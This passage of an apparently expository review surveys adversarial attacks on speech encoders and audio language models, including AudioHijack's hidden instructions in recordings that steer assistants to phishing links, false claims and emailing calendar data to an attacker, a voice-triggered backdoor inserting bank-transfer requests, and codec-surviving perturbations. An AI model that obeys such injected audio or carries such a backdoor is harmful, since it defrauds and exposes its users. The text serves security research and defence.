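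*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed why this is weak protection. The attacker runs the real model forwards, including the step, but replaces the step with a similar smooth function when calculating backwards. In the example, the attacker can treat the tokeniser as returning the feature unchanged, which gives a slope of 1. If the wanted answer needs token 1, the attacker can then calculate that the feature should be raised, whether it is at 0.1 or 0.49. Each update is only roughly right, so the search may take longer.

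They tried this and related methods on nine defences for image classifiers, all from one 2018 conference. Seven relied on blocking or distorting the gradient. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

Thermometer encoding was the defence most like a tokeniser. It replaces each colour value with a row of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers reported 50% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% with the same perturbation budget.

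An audio tokeniser needs a different approximation because the language model replaces each token number with one of its own vectors, which often differs in length from the codebook entry. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) convert a feature's distances to all the codebook entries into smooth weights. They use these weights to mix the language model's vectors in the backward pass. Their attack had average success rates above 90% on GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, which use discrete tokens.

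### Attacking before the rounding

An attacker can also leave quantisation out of the calculation. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations that turn the encoder's pre-quantisation vectors away from their original directions. If the vectors move far enough, the tokens change too.

The attack changed 99.88% of the tokens on the S³ tokeniser, one of the networks used to compute it, while random noise with the same energy changed 56.12%. In a related measurement, the attacked vectors drifted by an average of 1.25, which is more than a right angle. The perturbations were only about 16 decibels below the speech, and listeners rated the audio quality at 3.0 out of 5, so they were clearly audible.

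Zhang and colleagues note that changed tokens don't always mean lost content. The effect on a task is therefore more informative than the number of changed tokens. They connected StableToken to a small language model that had to identify what the speaker of a command wanted. They trained the model on clean recordings and tested it with the vectors from either before or after quantisation. The table gives scores out of 100.

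| Input | Before quantisation | After quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 96.7 | 91.0 |
| Random noise | 95.4 | 89.5 |
| Designed noise | 35.0 | 27.9 |

Both columns come from the same encoder, so this is close to a direct comparison of continuous features and tokens. Quantisation lowered the score on clean speech by 5.7 points and did not protect against designed noise, which lowered the score by 61.7 points before quantisation and 63.1 after it. StableToken was built to resist random noise, but its resistance did not extend to designed noise. The comparison covers only one tokeniser and one task, but it contradicts the idea that tokens are safer simply because they are discrete.

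### What a smaller codebook costs

The number of tokens may matter more than the rounding. A small codebook gives an attacker fewer distinct inputs for steering the language model, which is how Chen and colleagues explain their much lower success on SpeechGPT, which has only 1,000 audio tokens. A small codebook should help most against attacks that need an exact sentence, since an attacker who will accept any error only has to push enough features across the nearest boundary.

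Converting continuous features to discrete tokens loses detail. Van Niekerk and colleagues rebuilt speech from Facto's features at 12.5 vectors a second and measured how many words a recogniser got wrong. The word error rate was 2.4% with continuous features, 5.0% with a codebook of 16,384 tokens and 5.6% with one of 8,192. A codebook of 1,000 tokens would probably lead to more errors at the same 12.5 vectors a second.

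Quantising deeper in the encoder also makes tokens more stable in noise, but they retain less detail about the speaker's tone of voice. When Song and colleagues moved StableToken's quantiser from layer 16 to layer 24 in a shorter training run, the unit edit distance in white noise fell from 18.7% to 13.7%, but emotion recognition accuracy fell from 67.4% to 59.5%.

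## When an attack on one model works on another

Researchers computed most of the attacks above on the same model that they then attacked. Someone without a product's weights can instead compute a perturbation on a model they do have, the source, and try it on the product, the target. Transfer is the success of a perturbation made for one model against another. It depends largely on what the two models have in common:

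- The same weights. A company runs a model that anyone can download, so the attacker has a copy of it. The company's service may still add hidden instructions, use other settings or process the sound differently.
- The same encoder. Both models compute the same vectors from a recording but pass them to different language models.
- The same training method. The weights differ, but the networks learned similar tasks from similar recordings.
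- Nothing obvious. The networks differ in design, task and training data.

A linear score shows why partial agreement between two models can be enough. Suppose source and target each multiply *n* samples by weights of size *w*, and an attacker moves every sample by *ε* in the direction that raises the source's score. If the two models' weights have the same sign for a share *p* of the samples, the target's score rises by

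*wεn*(2*p* − 1)

With full agreement (*p* = 1), the target's score rises as much as the source's. At *p* = 0.5, the changes cancel out. At *p* = 0.55, the target's score rises by a tenth of the maximum. For one second of sound, that is still about 13 times the typical effect of random noise at the same level.

A small change like this may cause an error, but producing a chosen sentence requires many such changes to work at once. If each word of a ten-word sentence transferred independently 80% of the time, the whole sentence would transfer only about 11% of the time.

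### How many models share an encoder

Liu and colleagues list the encoders of the 22 audio language models they tested on disturbed speech:

| Encoder | Models | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | LLaMA-Omni2 (five sizes), VocalNet (three versions), Qwen2.5-Omni (two sizes), Qwen2-Audio | 11 |
| Whisper small or medium | Mini-Omni, Mini-Omni2, MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 3 |
| AF-Whisper, a variant of Whisper | Audio Flamingo 3 | 1 |
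| The developer's own tokeniser | Kimi-Audio, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, GLM-4-Voice | 3 |
| AuT, Alibaba's own encoder | Qwen3-Omni (three versions) | 3 |
| Not disclosed | GPT-4o-Audio | 1 |

Fifteen of the 22 use some form of Whisper. Kimi-Audio also adds Whisper features to its tokens, which brings the total to at least 16. The list doesn't show what the other two tokenisers are built on.

These models' encoders aren't all identical, though, because some developers trained Whisper's encoder further, as Alibaba did for Qwen2-Audio. Having Whisper doesn't make it easier to attack Qwen3-Omni, but an attacker can download Qwen3-Omni itself.

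### A recording with hidden orders

AudioHijack, which Chen and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, is an attack on somebody else's conversation with an assistant. A third party alters a recording, such as a podcast, and a user later plays it to the assistant and asks for a summary. The attacker can't see or change the user's request, whereas in most jailbreaks the attacker is also the user and controls everything the model receives. An attacker could also speak in an online meeting that an assistant is transcribing, or post a sound file where an automated agent will fetch it.

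The attack makes the model begin its reply with words the attacker has chosen, such as a claim that the recording is empty, a phishing link or a statement that the model will download a particular file. A language model bases each new word partly on those it has already written, so after writing that it will download the file, it tends to call the download tool.

Chen and colleagues needed the complete weights of the source model. Their search minimised the sum of three terms:

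average loss for the wanted reply + *α* × distance from an echoing copy of the recording + *β* × shortfall in attention to the sound

The first term averages over many different user requests because the attacker doesn't know which one to expect. The second term keeps the altered recording sounding natural. In failed attacks, the language model drew more on the user's request than on the altered recording, so the third term adds a penalty whenever attention to the recording falls below a set minimum.

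Computing an attack for many different requests made it much more likely to work on new ones. On Voxtral-Mini, attacks computed for a single request worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the goal and on whether the search included the attention term. When attacks were computed for many requests, the rate was always above 77%.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models, of which nine use continuous features, three use discrete tokens and one, Kimi-Audio, is a hybrid. They tried each attack on 100 requests that they hadn't used in the search. For goals that didn't involve tools, such as making the model give false information or refuse to help, the average success rate was between 84% and 94%.

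The overall range of 79% to 96% comes from the three models that could use tools (Ultravox, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini). The average was highest for an unwanted web search and lowest for a two-step task in which the model had to read the user's calendar and then email the entries to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini completed both steps only 59% of the time, mostly because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

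SpeechGPT, whose codebook has only 1,000 audio tokens, was the exception, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. The other two discrete-token models each have more than 16,300 tokens and were about as vulnerable as the models with continuous features. Codebook size is a plausible explanation, but SpeechGPT also differs from those two in its tokeniser and language model, and one exception isn't enough to tell which difference protected it.

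An attack can work even if it alters only part of a recording. In a test on the small model Gemma-3n, Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of a longer clip to make the model answer that it had heard nothing. This worked 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%.

### Echoes instead of hiss

In a room, sound reaches a listener directly and again as many weaker echoes from the walls. The recorded sound is a sum of delayed copies:

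*x*′(*t*) = Σₖ *h*(*k*) *x*(*t* − *k*)

Here *h*(*k*) sets the loudness of the copy delayed by *k* samples. AudioHijack starts from the echo pattern of a real room and adjusts *h* slightly for each short stretch of the recording. It then restores the original overall volume.

Changes of this kind are hard to notice because they are made of the recording's own sound. They are strongest when the recording is loud, which helps mask them, and they fade soon after it goes silent, whereas added noise tends to continue through the pauses as a hiss. Listeners also expect some echo in a room.

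For speech, Chen and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.3 decibels with the echo method. Perturbations added to the waveform had a ratio of 22.2 decibels when the search penalised their size, and 9.9 when it only limited the change to each sample. On an automatic measure of speech quality, the echo method scored 3.16, and the added perturbations scored 2.23 and 1.18 respectively.

However, the ratios for the echo method compare the attack with a recording that already has reverberation, so they leave out the change made by the reverberation. Suppose the original has an amplitude of 1, the room's echoes add 0.3 and the attacker's adjustments add another 0.037. The ratio is 29 decibels against the echoing version but only about 10 against the original. The echoing version is a reasonable reference for judging whether the result resembles an ordinary recording made in a room, but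 measuring how much the attack changed the sound requires a comparison with the original.

Chen and colleagues ran no listening test and relied on automatic measures and pictures of the spectrum. Their paper therefore doesn't establish the claim by Futurism, a technology news site, that the altered audio is completely undetectable to the human ear. A listener who knows the original audio would probably notice the added echo, but a user who has never heard the original has nothing to compare the altered version with.

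### The same sounds on commercial services

Chen and colleagues then sent their recordings to three commercial voice models through the companies' online interfaces. They had already attacked two of these models locally, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. The third was Mistral's Voxtral-Small. They report that the two Voxtral models share an encoder but have different language models, with about 3 billion parameters in Mini and 24 billion in Small.

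This is a natural experiment on the value of a shared encoder. The two Voxtral columns show success rates, in per cent, for recordings computed on the local Voxtral-Mini, and the Phi-4 column shows them for recordings computed on the local Phi-4-Multimodal.

| Attacker's goal | Phi-4-Multimodal service | Voxtral-Mini service | Voxtral-Small service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to hear nothing | 88 | 97 | 57 |
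| Refuse to help | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| Give false information | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Give a phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Change persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuse a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

The attack's average success rate over the six goals was 72% on the Voxtral-Mini service and 45% on Voxtral-Small, so changing the language model reduced it by more than a third. The rate fell most for the phishing link, probably because the model has to produce an exact web address, whereas many different sentences count as a refusal.

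Even on the matching services, some recordings failed. Chen and colleagues sent only recordings that had already worked on their own copy, 50 for each type of goal. The models choose their words partly at random, so a recording that worked once may fail the next time. The services also described tools to the model in an unknown format, and the online version of Voxtral-Mini may have differed from the downloaded one.

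The successes on Voxtral-Small can't all be credited to the shared encoder, because Mistral also made Voxtral-Mini and probably trained both models on similar data. A fairer test would also play the Voxtral-Mini recordings to a model with a different encoder, such as Phi-4-Multimodal. If they failed there, the evidence that the shared encoder explains the successes would be much stronger.

The experiment may also understate the risk from a shared encoder. AudioHijack's search ran through Voxtral-Mini's language model, so the perturbation it found could depend on quirks that Voxtral-Small lacks. A perturbation that only makes the encoder's output resemble its output for a spoken command doesn't depend on those quirks and might transfer better to another language model. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper's encoder-only attack worked this way, but they tested it only on Qwen2-Audio.

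Chen and colleagues told Microsoft and Mistral about the attack before publishing. Mistral didn't respond to IEEE Spectrum's request for comment, Futurism reports. Microsoft thanked the researchers and pointed out that they had tested the model directly, while developers build models into applications and can use Microsoft's tools and guidance to add further protections.

Microsoft's description of the test is accurate. Chen and colleagues defined the tools themselves and acknowledge that they didn't attack complete products or devices. But in its reply, Microsoft leaves protection to each developer and doesn't dispute that the model follows instructions hidden in a recording. Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation showed that a simple safeguard can help. Chen and colleagues also tried several ways to detect the attack, with mixed results.

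### What self-supervised recognisers share

For years, targeted attacks on speech recognisers hardly transferred between models. An earlier study by Abdullah and others found that attacks meant to produce a chosen sentence did not transfer between copies of DeepSpeech2, even when the copies had the same training settings. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) found that such attacks do transfer when the recognisers have self-supervised pretraining.

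Researchers altered 85 short recordings so that two speech recognisers, one built on wav2vec 2.0 and one on HuBERT, would transcribe a sentence chosen by the attacker. The perturbations were about 30 decibels quieter than the speech. The researchers then tested the files on 12 other recognisers and measured how much of the attacker's sentence appeared in the transcript and how much of the original was lost.

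| Recognisers attacked | Number | Attacker's sentence produced, % | Original sentence lost, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, pretrained on audiobooks like the sources | 6 | 50–81 | 100 |
| Self-supervised, pretrained on other or more varied recordings | 2 | 20–22 | 100 |
| Not self-supervised | 4 | 6–8 | 63–91 |

The first column of percentages is 1 minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, so partly correct sentences get some credit. The second is the word error rate against the original sentence, capped at 100%. The four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining got most of the original words wrong but produced almost none of the attacker's, so an attack's ability to cause errors transfers much more easily than its ability to make a model output a chosen sentence.

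The 12 recognisers differed in many ways, so Olivier and colleagues also compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with and without pretraining. In this comparison they scored attacks by the percentage of matching characters, which would be 15% to 20% for two unrelated sentences. Attacks scored 25% to 47% when transferred between pretrained models that had learned from the same amount of transcribed speech. Attacks made on a pretrained model scored at most 11% on a model without pretraining.

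The models without pretraining were also less accurate, which might have made them harder to steer. To check this, the team attacked a pretrained model with a similar word error rate of about 11% on clean speech. The attack's success rate was still about 43%, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

Their explanation is that pretrained models learn more of the same features. Speech is redundant, so a recogniser can transcribe it using only some of the available cues, and two recognisers may use different ones. A self-supervised network has to predict hidden parts of the audio, which requires many more of the cues, so two such networks are likely to share more of them. An attack that relies on a particular cue is then more likely to work on the target, because the target is more likely to use that cue too.

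Olivier and colleagues tested one consequence of this overlap, though they didn't measure the overlap directly. If an attack with a precise goal relies on more features than one with a loose goal, it should transfer less often. They trained five small recognisers without self-supervised pretraining and tried to add only the word "But" to the start of each transcript. This attack transferred 18% of the time, compared with 0% for whole sentences in the earlier work on DeepSpeech2. The low success of phishing links on Voxtral-Small fits this pattern.

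Whether an attack transfers also depends on how the attacker searches for the perturbation. Olivier and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the source models during the search, as developers often do in training. This slowed the attack on the source models, but without it the perturbations relied on peculiarities of those models and did not transfer to other models.

### Attacks between Whisper and other encoders

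Whisper was trained with transcripts, so on this account it should share fewer features with HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0 than those two share with each other. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues compared small Whisper and HuBERT encoders and found few common features at the last layer, which is consistent with this. The account also fits Xie and colleagues' finding that perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 barely affected Whisper small. Hussain and colleagues likewise describe encoder attacks as specific to the encoder they were made for.

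*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports an exception, in which recordings made to attack Whisper small also disrupted recognisers built on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The attack alters features from a self-supervised speech model, then resynthesises the voice. It may transfer between model families because HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 rely on the same kind of feature, whereas a faint waveform perturbation can exploit a weakness found only in the model it was made to attack. Transfer is also easier because the attack only has to cause errors, not produce a chosen sentence.

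An attacker without a copy of the target's encoder can sometimes cause errors in a transcript, but there is much less evidence that they can make the model produce a transcript of their choosing.

### Altered models instead of altered sounds

An adversarial perturbation changes the sound and leaves the model intact. To plant a backdoor, an attacker retrains the model to misbehave when a certain trigger is present, then distributes it or slips it into a company's supply chain. A perturbation may fail on a second model, but everyone who downloads the retrained model also gets the backdoor.

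In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used a particular person's ordinary voice as the trigger. Once the model is in use, the attacker needs no access to the audio, and a filter for suspicious sounds has nothing to detect. They retrained several models with two minutes of real speech from the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of cloned speech. Whisper medium then transcribed 90.2% of new recordings of her as a fixed phrase, but only 1.7% of recordings of other people. For four other actors, the success rate was between 50% and 68%.

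In a more harmful version, Whisper medium added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to 93.2% of Dench's transcripts. When Krčo and colleagues passed these transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent. (The paper's abstract gives somewhat higher figures for both steps.) In this cascade, the attack leaves the language model unchanged but gives it text containing an instruction that nobody spoke.

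The backdoor relies on information that Whisper's encoder keeps even though transcription doesn't require it. A linear classifier could distinguish Dench from other speakers with about 98% accuracy from the last encoder layer, whether or not the attacker had first trained the model to tell speakers apart. That training made the speaker's identity far more prominent in the vectors. Copying the output of one late encoder layer from a model with this training into a backdoored model without it made the second model produce the fixed phrase in 12 of 16 recordings where it had previously failed to.

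Retraining on harmless speech removed the backdoor from Whisper almost completely, leaving a success rate of at most 2.3% for the two actors tested. On Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, retraining on one collection of speeches reduced the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%. A company that retrains a downloaded model may therefore remove a backdoor without knowing it was there, but it can't rely on retraining to do so.

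Krčo and colleagues poisoned complete models, not an encoder later built into another product. This backdoor might do nothing in an audio language model that uses only Whisper's encoder, because Whisper's decoder writes the attacker's text. The encoder would still distinguish the chosen speaker unusually clearly, but the new language model would not have been trained to link that distinction to a harmful reply.

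## What survives compression and playback through the air

In most of the experiments above, the model received the attacker's sound file unaltered. In everyday use, something usually alters the sound before it reaches the model. Roh and colleagues list common cases: messaging apps compress voice notes with the Opus codec, internet calls use Opus or the older telephone codec G.711, and streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3. A sound that an attacker plays to somebody else's device passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone instead.

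Each of these channels keeps some features and removes others. According to *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025), MP3 uses a model of human hearing, Opus predicts sound from the preceding audio, and EnCodec is a neural network trained to compress audio on a large collection of recordings. A room adds overlapping echoes, which also cause ordinary transcription errors.

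A microphone can even add sound that wasn't there. *MetaGuardian* (2025) describes how a microphone's amplifier responds nonlinearly to ultrasound, creating new components in the range of speech. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this effect to deliver spoken prompts to speech-driven language models without listeners noticing. The encoder then receives something close to ordinary speech, so the attack doesn't depend on any weakness in the encoder.

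### The early case for compression

Codecs such as MP3 save space by storing less detail for sounds that people won't miss. Attackers try to make perturbations that people won't notice, so compression looked like a natural defence. In *ADAGIO*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) tested it against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. They made 500 altered recordings, each meant to be transcribed as a chosen phrase, and passed them through MP3 or the speech codec AMR.

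| Compression | Word error rate without attack, % | Word error rate with attack, % | Attack success rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 128.7 | 92.45 |
| AMR | 48.8 | 66.6 | 0 |
| MP3 | 40.0 | 78.0 | 0 |

Compression removed the attacker's phrase every time but recovered only some of the speaker's words. After MP3, the word error rate on attacked recordings was still nearly twice the rate on ordinary ones. AMR recovered more of the attacked speech than MP3 did, but it also degraded unattacked speech more.

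Das and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around a defence the attacker knows about. They considered such attacks too slow and unreliable. But earlier that year, Carlini and Wagner had made perturbations that survived MP3 compression. MP3 blocks the gradient, so they left the compression out of the backward calculation, as attackers do with tokenisers. The perturbations had to be about 15 decibels louder, or 5.6 times the amplitude, which made them easier to hear.

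A codec may protect a model much less against an attacker who knows about it. Suppose each unit of added sound raises a model's score by 1 in the low frequency band and by 2 in the high band, and a codec passes the low band intact but only a tenth of the high band. Attackers can add one unit. An attacker who doesn't know about the codec chooses the high band, and the codec cuts the effect from 2 to 0.2. An attacker who does know chooses the low band and gets an effect of 1. The codec therefore only halves the strongest attack, though a test with the first attacker alone would show a tenfold reduction. Weakening the strongest attack further would require cutting the low band, which may carry speech the model needs.

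In *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022) tried a filter designed for speech that converts a recording into a mel spectrogram, then uses a neural network to generate a new waveform from it. They expected the spectrogram to retain the words better than it retained the perturbation.

Converting the audio to a mel spectrogram and back gave little protection by itself. Under one attack, the recogniser DeepSpeech2 had a word error rate of 87.9% with no defence and 84.2% with the generator MelGAN. Adding random noise to the spectrogram lowered the rate to 52.4%. In a smaller test, where the undefended rate was 85.6%, the generator WaveGAN lowered it to 39.2% without added noise. Both generators start from a mel spectrogram, so most of the difference between them must come from something else. An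 encoder such as Whisper's already takes a log-mel spectrogram as input, so the conversion would remove little of what it normally receives.

Randomness is a more likely explanation for WaveGAN's lead. WaveGAN takes random noise as an extra input, so the attacker's gradient varies from step to step. Averaging the gradient over five runs is a standard way to counter this, and it raised the error rate for MelGAN with noise from 52.4% to 63.3%. Mehlman and colleagues describe this test only for MelGAN, so WaveGAN's lead may be partly due to the attack not averaging gradients. Both defences also added about 5 percentage points to the error rate on ordinary speech.

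They then matched the added noise to the frequencies that one attack had used, which lowered the error rate under that attack from 64.0% to 52.4%. Under an attack with a different kind of perturbation budget, the same matching raised the rate from 25.8% to 65.6%, so a filter that suits one attack can work poorly against another.

### Designed noise from a loudspeaker

Carlini and Wagner's perturbations failed when played through a loudspeaker. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) designed noise that still worked on Qwen2-Audio after they played it from a laptop and recorded it on an iPhone.

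Adversarial noise supplied as an audio file made the model output each of three chosen sentences every time, including a request to send money. Noise computed only for use as a file never worked after being played through the air. Searching for noise that also tolerates time shifts, other noise and missing frequency bands raised the success rate after playback to 100%. Tolerance of missing bands mattered most, since the success rate was zero without it and at least 70% with it.

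These rates come from ten outputs with different random seeds. They show that playback can work, but not how often it would work in other rooms. The input also contained only the attacker's noise, without anyone speaking over it. The noise could reach a tenth of the maximum amplitude in the file, which is comparable to speech, so people nearby would probably hear it but not recognise it as a command.

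Their disruptive attack plays noise while a user is talking. The search for this noise uses only the encoder and pushes the encoder's output away from its output for the clean speech. When supplied as an audio file, the noise changed the transcripts by an average of 55% of their words, compared with 21% for random noise under the same limit. With a limit ten times lower, the figures were 28% and 21%.

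Sadasivan and colleagues measured perplexity for playback through the air. Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probability to its own output. Across 100 transcripts of 25 recordings, it averaged 1.0 for clean speech, 3.0 with random noise and 14.1 with designed noise. The designed noise clearly lowered the model's confidence in its transcripts, but the values varied widely between transcripts, and perplexity doesn't measure how many words were wrong.

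Sadasivan and colleagues use "transfer" to mean that an attack still works under a new system instruction, not on another model. When they told Qwen2-Audio to ignore background noise, the attack still produced "Hey Qwen" every time, and perplexity under the disruptive attack fell only to 12.0.

Attacks played through the air weaken with distance. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested sounds that play just after a user's request and make the model reply with a fixed refusal. Across eight audio language models, 66% to 84% of attempts succeeded at one metre and 22% to 44% at three metres. On Qwen-Audio, sounds computed without simulated echoes never worked through the air, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, so loudness alone didn't make up for the distortion. *From Prompt to Perturbation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini were also vulnerable to recordings played 1.5 metres from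 a microphone. Hussain and colleagues found that their attacks on audio-video models still worked under simulated room acoustics.

Sadasivan and colleagues also processed the "Hey Qwen" noise in ways they had not accounted for in the search. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Processing | Original file | Recording made through the air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Sample rate changed by 20% | 100 | 0 |
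| Sample rate changed by 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100 | 100 |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70 | 0 |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kilobits a second | 0 | 0 |
| EnCodec, 24 kilobits a second | 50 | 0 |

They call the neural codec the most effective defence. Even a modest change of sample rate stopped the recorded version, so the attack had apparently only just survived playback. They don't report what the same processing does to ordinary speech, which matters because EnCodec at 1.5 kilobits a second discards a lot of the audio. They also expect adaptive attackers to get past these filters, since the noise in their own experiments survived time shifts once the search included them.

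### An attack made from what a codec keeps

CodecAttack, which Roh and colleagues published in May 2026, challenges the hope that codecs would defend against adversarial audio. It alters the vectors inside EnCodec, skips the rounding step and saves the decoder's output as an ordinary file, so the attacker can make only changes that EnCodec's decoder can produce. The attacker runs EnCodec on their computer, and the victim's system doesn't have to use it.

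The search also passes the sound through Opus at varying bitrates, using the same shortcut for the backward pass that Carlini and Wagner used for MP3. In one test on music at 32 kilobits per second and below, the full method had a success rate of up to 60%, compared with zero when this step was left out.

Roh and colleagues considered three hypothetical targets: a bank's voice agent, software that assesses job interviews, and classifiers for uploaded music. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker's exact text appeared in the model's reply. The table shows success rates for 50 bank requests to Qwen2-Audio. The waveform attack was prepared for Opus compression in the same way and had the same signal-to-noise ratio, about 6 decibels.

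| Compression, kilobits a second | CodecAttack, % | Waveform attack, % |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 | 10 | 2 |
| Opus, 32 | 50 | 16 |
| Opus, 64 | 80 | 24 |
| Opus, 128 | 88 | 26 |
| MP3, 128 | 88 | 24 |
| AAC, 128 | 2 | 0 |

Across four Opus bitrates from 64 to 192 kilobits a second, CodecAttack had an average success rate of 85.5%, while the waveform attack never exceeded 26%. The paper's abstract presents 85.5% as an average over three models and all three uses, but the figure exactly matches the result of this one experiment. Individual results vary widely. At 128 kilobits a second, Audio Flamingo 3 gave the attacker's text for 48% of bank requests and 100% of copyright checks on music. The published rates at 64, 128 and 192 average about 83% over all models and uses, or 71% with Mandarin interviews included.

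The comparison with the waveform attack doesn't include that attack's success rate on uncompressed files. The attack may have been weak before any compression, since it succeeded about as rarely at 192 kilobits a second (26%) as at 64 (24%), although the higher bitrate preserves far more of the sound. The comparison therefore shows that CodecAttack survives compression well, but not that compression caused the waveform attack's low success rate.

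Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to frequency. CodecAttack put 88.4% of its energy below 4 kilohertz, where codecs use most of their bits, compared with 70.1% for the waveform attack. Within any one frequency range, Opus preserved the two perturbations about equally well. CodecAttack's low frequencies come largely from EnCodec's decoder, since even random changes to EnCodec's vectors put about 92% of their energy below 4 kilohertz. CodecAttack's search then roughly doubled the share below 400 hertz, from 21% to 42%.

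This is a good explanation at low bitrates, because Opus at 16 kilobits per second removes frequencies above about 4 kilohertz. It is less convincing at 128 kilobits per second, where Opus keeps much higher frequencies and the gap between the attacks is even wider. A waveform attack confined to low frequencies would test the explanation directly.

### Speech, music and AAC

AAC was the hardest of the three codecs for CodecAttack to survive, mainly on speech. Each cell shows the success rate (%) before and after AAC compression at 128 kbps.

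| Model | Bank requests | English interviews | Music: is it AI-made? | Music: copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 88 → 2 | 92 → 8 | 97.5 → 85 | 100 → 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82 → 66 | 84 → 76 | 95 → 65 | 100 → 84.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 44 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 97.5 → 65 | 100 → 77.8 |

Roh and colleagues suggest that the bass in music masks the perturbation, and that AAC preserves masked sound. But codecs based on human hearing usually save space by encoding masked sound less precisely, so this account needs more support. The music attacks also had easier targets, which were all single-clause verdicts. And the pattern doesn't hold for Qwen2.5-Omni, where AAC reduced the attack's success by 8 points on interviews and 30 on detecting AI-made music, so what survives a codec evidently depends on the model as well as the sound.

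Measurements at the encoder support the same conclusion. On bank requests to Qwen2-Audio, AAC at 128 kilobits a second moved the encoder's output only about a tenth as far as the attack had, yet the success rate fell from 88% to 2%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, AAC moved the output 7% as far as the attack had, and most attacks still worked. These proportions are similar, so the direction of the shift probably matters here too, as with the fan and the cough.

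CodecAttack needs full access to the target model, and a perturbation made for one of the three models didn't work on the other two. Roh and colleagues delivered every attack as a digital file, with no loudspeaker or microphone. They also didn't test G.711, a standard telephone codec, although the bank scenario involves a phone call.

The changes are easy to hear. At 6 decibels, the perturbation has half the amplitude of the speech. The altered bank requests scored 0.90 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility, but only 1.7 on a measure of quality where untouched speech scores about 4.6. Halving the perturbation budget raised quality to 2.6 but reduced success on uncompressed bank requests to 58% for Qwen2-Audio and 30% for Qwen2.5-Omni. A human listener might attribute the distortion to a bad line, but there may be no human listening when an automated bank agent takes the call.

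### When a codec works as a filter

CodecAttack doesn't show whether EnCodec would stop an adaptive attacker, because Roh and colleagues didn't use EnCodec with its rounding step as a defence. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested this more directly by placing codecs in front of small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They attacked both models with a very faint perturbation, at most 0.001 per sample. The table gives word error rates in per cent when the attacker ignores the codec.

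| Filter | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| None | 38.5 | 10.1 |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 17.5 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| EnCodec | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| DAC | 11.1 | 6.3 |
| Mimi | 8.9 | 5.2 |

The neural codecs helped both recognisers. MP3 at 8 kilobits a second and Opus at 4.5 halved Whisper's error rate but made wav2vec 2.0 less accurate than it was with no filter. The attack had done wav2vec 2.0 little harm, so the damage compression did to the speech outweighed the benefit.

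A filter protects a model only if it removes features that the attacker relies on and the encoder reacts to, while keeping those required for the task. In a neural codec, the number of rounding stages controls this tradeoff. Using fewer stages removes more of the perturbation but also does more damage to the speech. Against an attacker who ignored the codec, an intermediate number of stages usually worked best.

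That advantage largely disappeared under a better attack. Prescott and colleagues first used the same shortcut as Carlini and Wagner. Even with a limit of 0.005, Whisper's error rate stayed at about 7% behind all three neural codecs, compared with 77% for an unprotected Whisper under the ordinary attack. But the rate was low mostly because the attack's search had barely made progress. When they replaced the rounding with smooth weights over the codebook entries, error rates rose substantially at low and middle settings. These attacks only had to cause errors, so we still don't know whether an attacker could push a chosen sentence through EnCodec at a low bitrate.

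A codec cannot remove an attack that consists of clear speech without also removing the user's speech. The fixed-refusal attack in *AudioJailbreak* still succeeded more than 90% of the time after AAC or MP3 compression. The attack's basic form includes a spoken instruction to ignore the user's request, and some of the recordings worked without a perturbation.

The model's task also limits how much a filter can remove. *UltraEval-Audio* (2026) compared neural codecs on clean speech and found that they differed only slightly in how well a recogniser could transcribe the result, but much more in how well they preserved the sound of the voice. A codec that doesn't harm transcription could therefore hurt a model that has to recognise who is speaking. It could also erase audio watermarks, which are faint changes that label a recording. Chen, Lai and colleagues note in *LATENT-MARK* that existing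 watermarks are vulnerable to neural compression, and they propose one designed to survive it, the same goal that Roh and colleagues pursued for an attack.

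## Defences at the encoder

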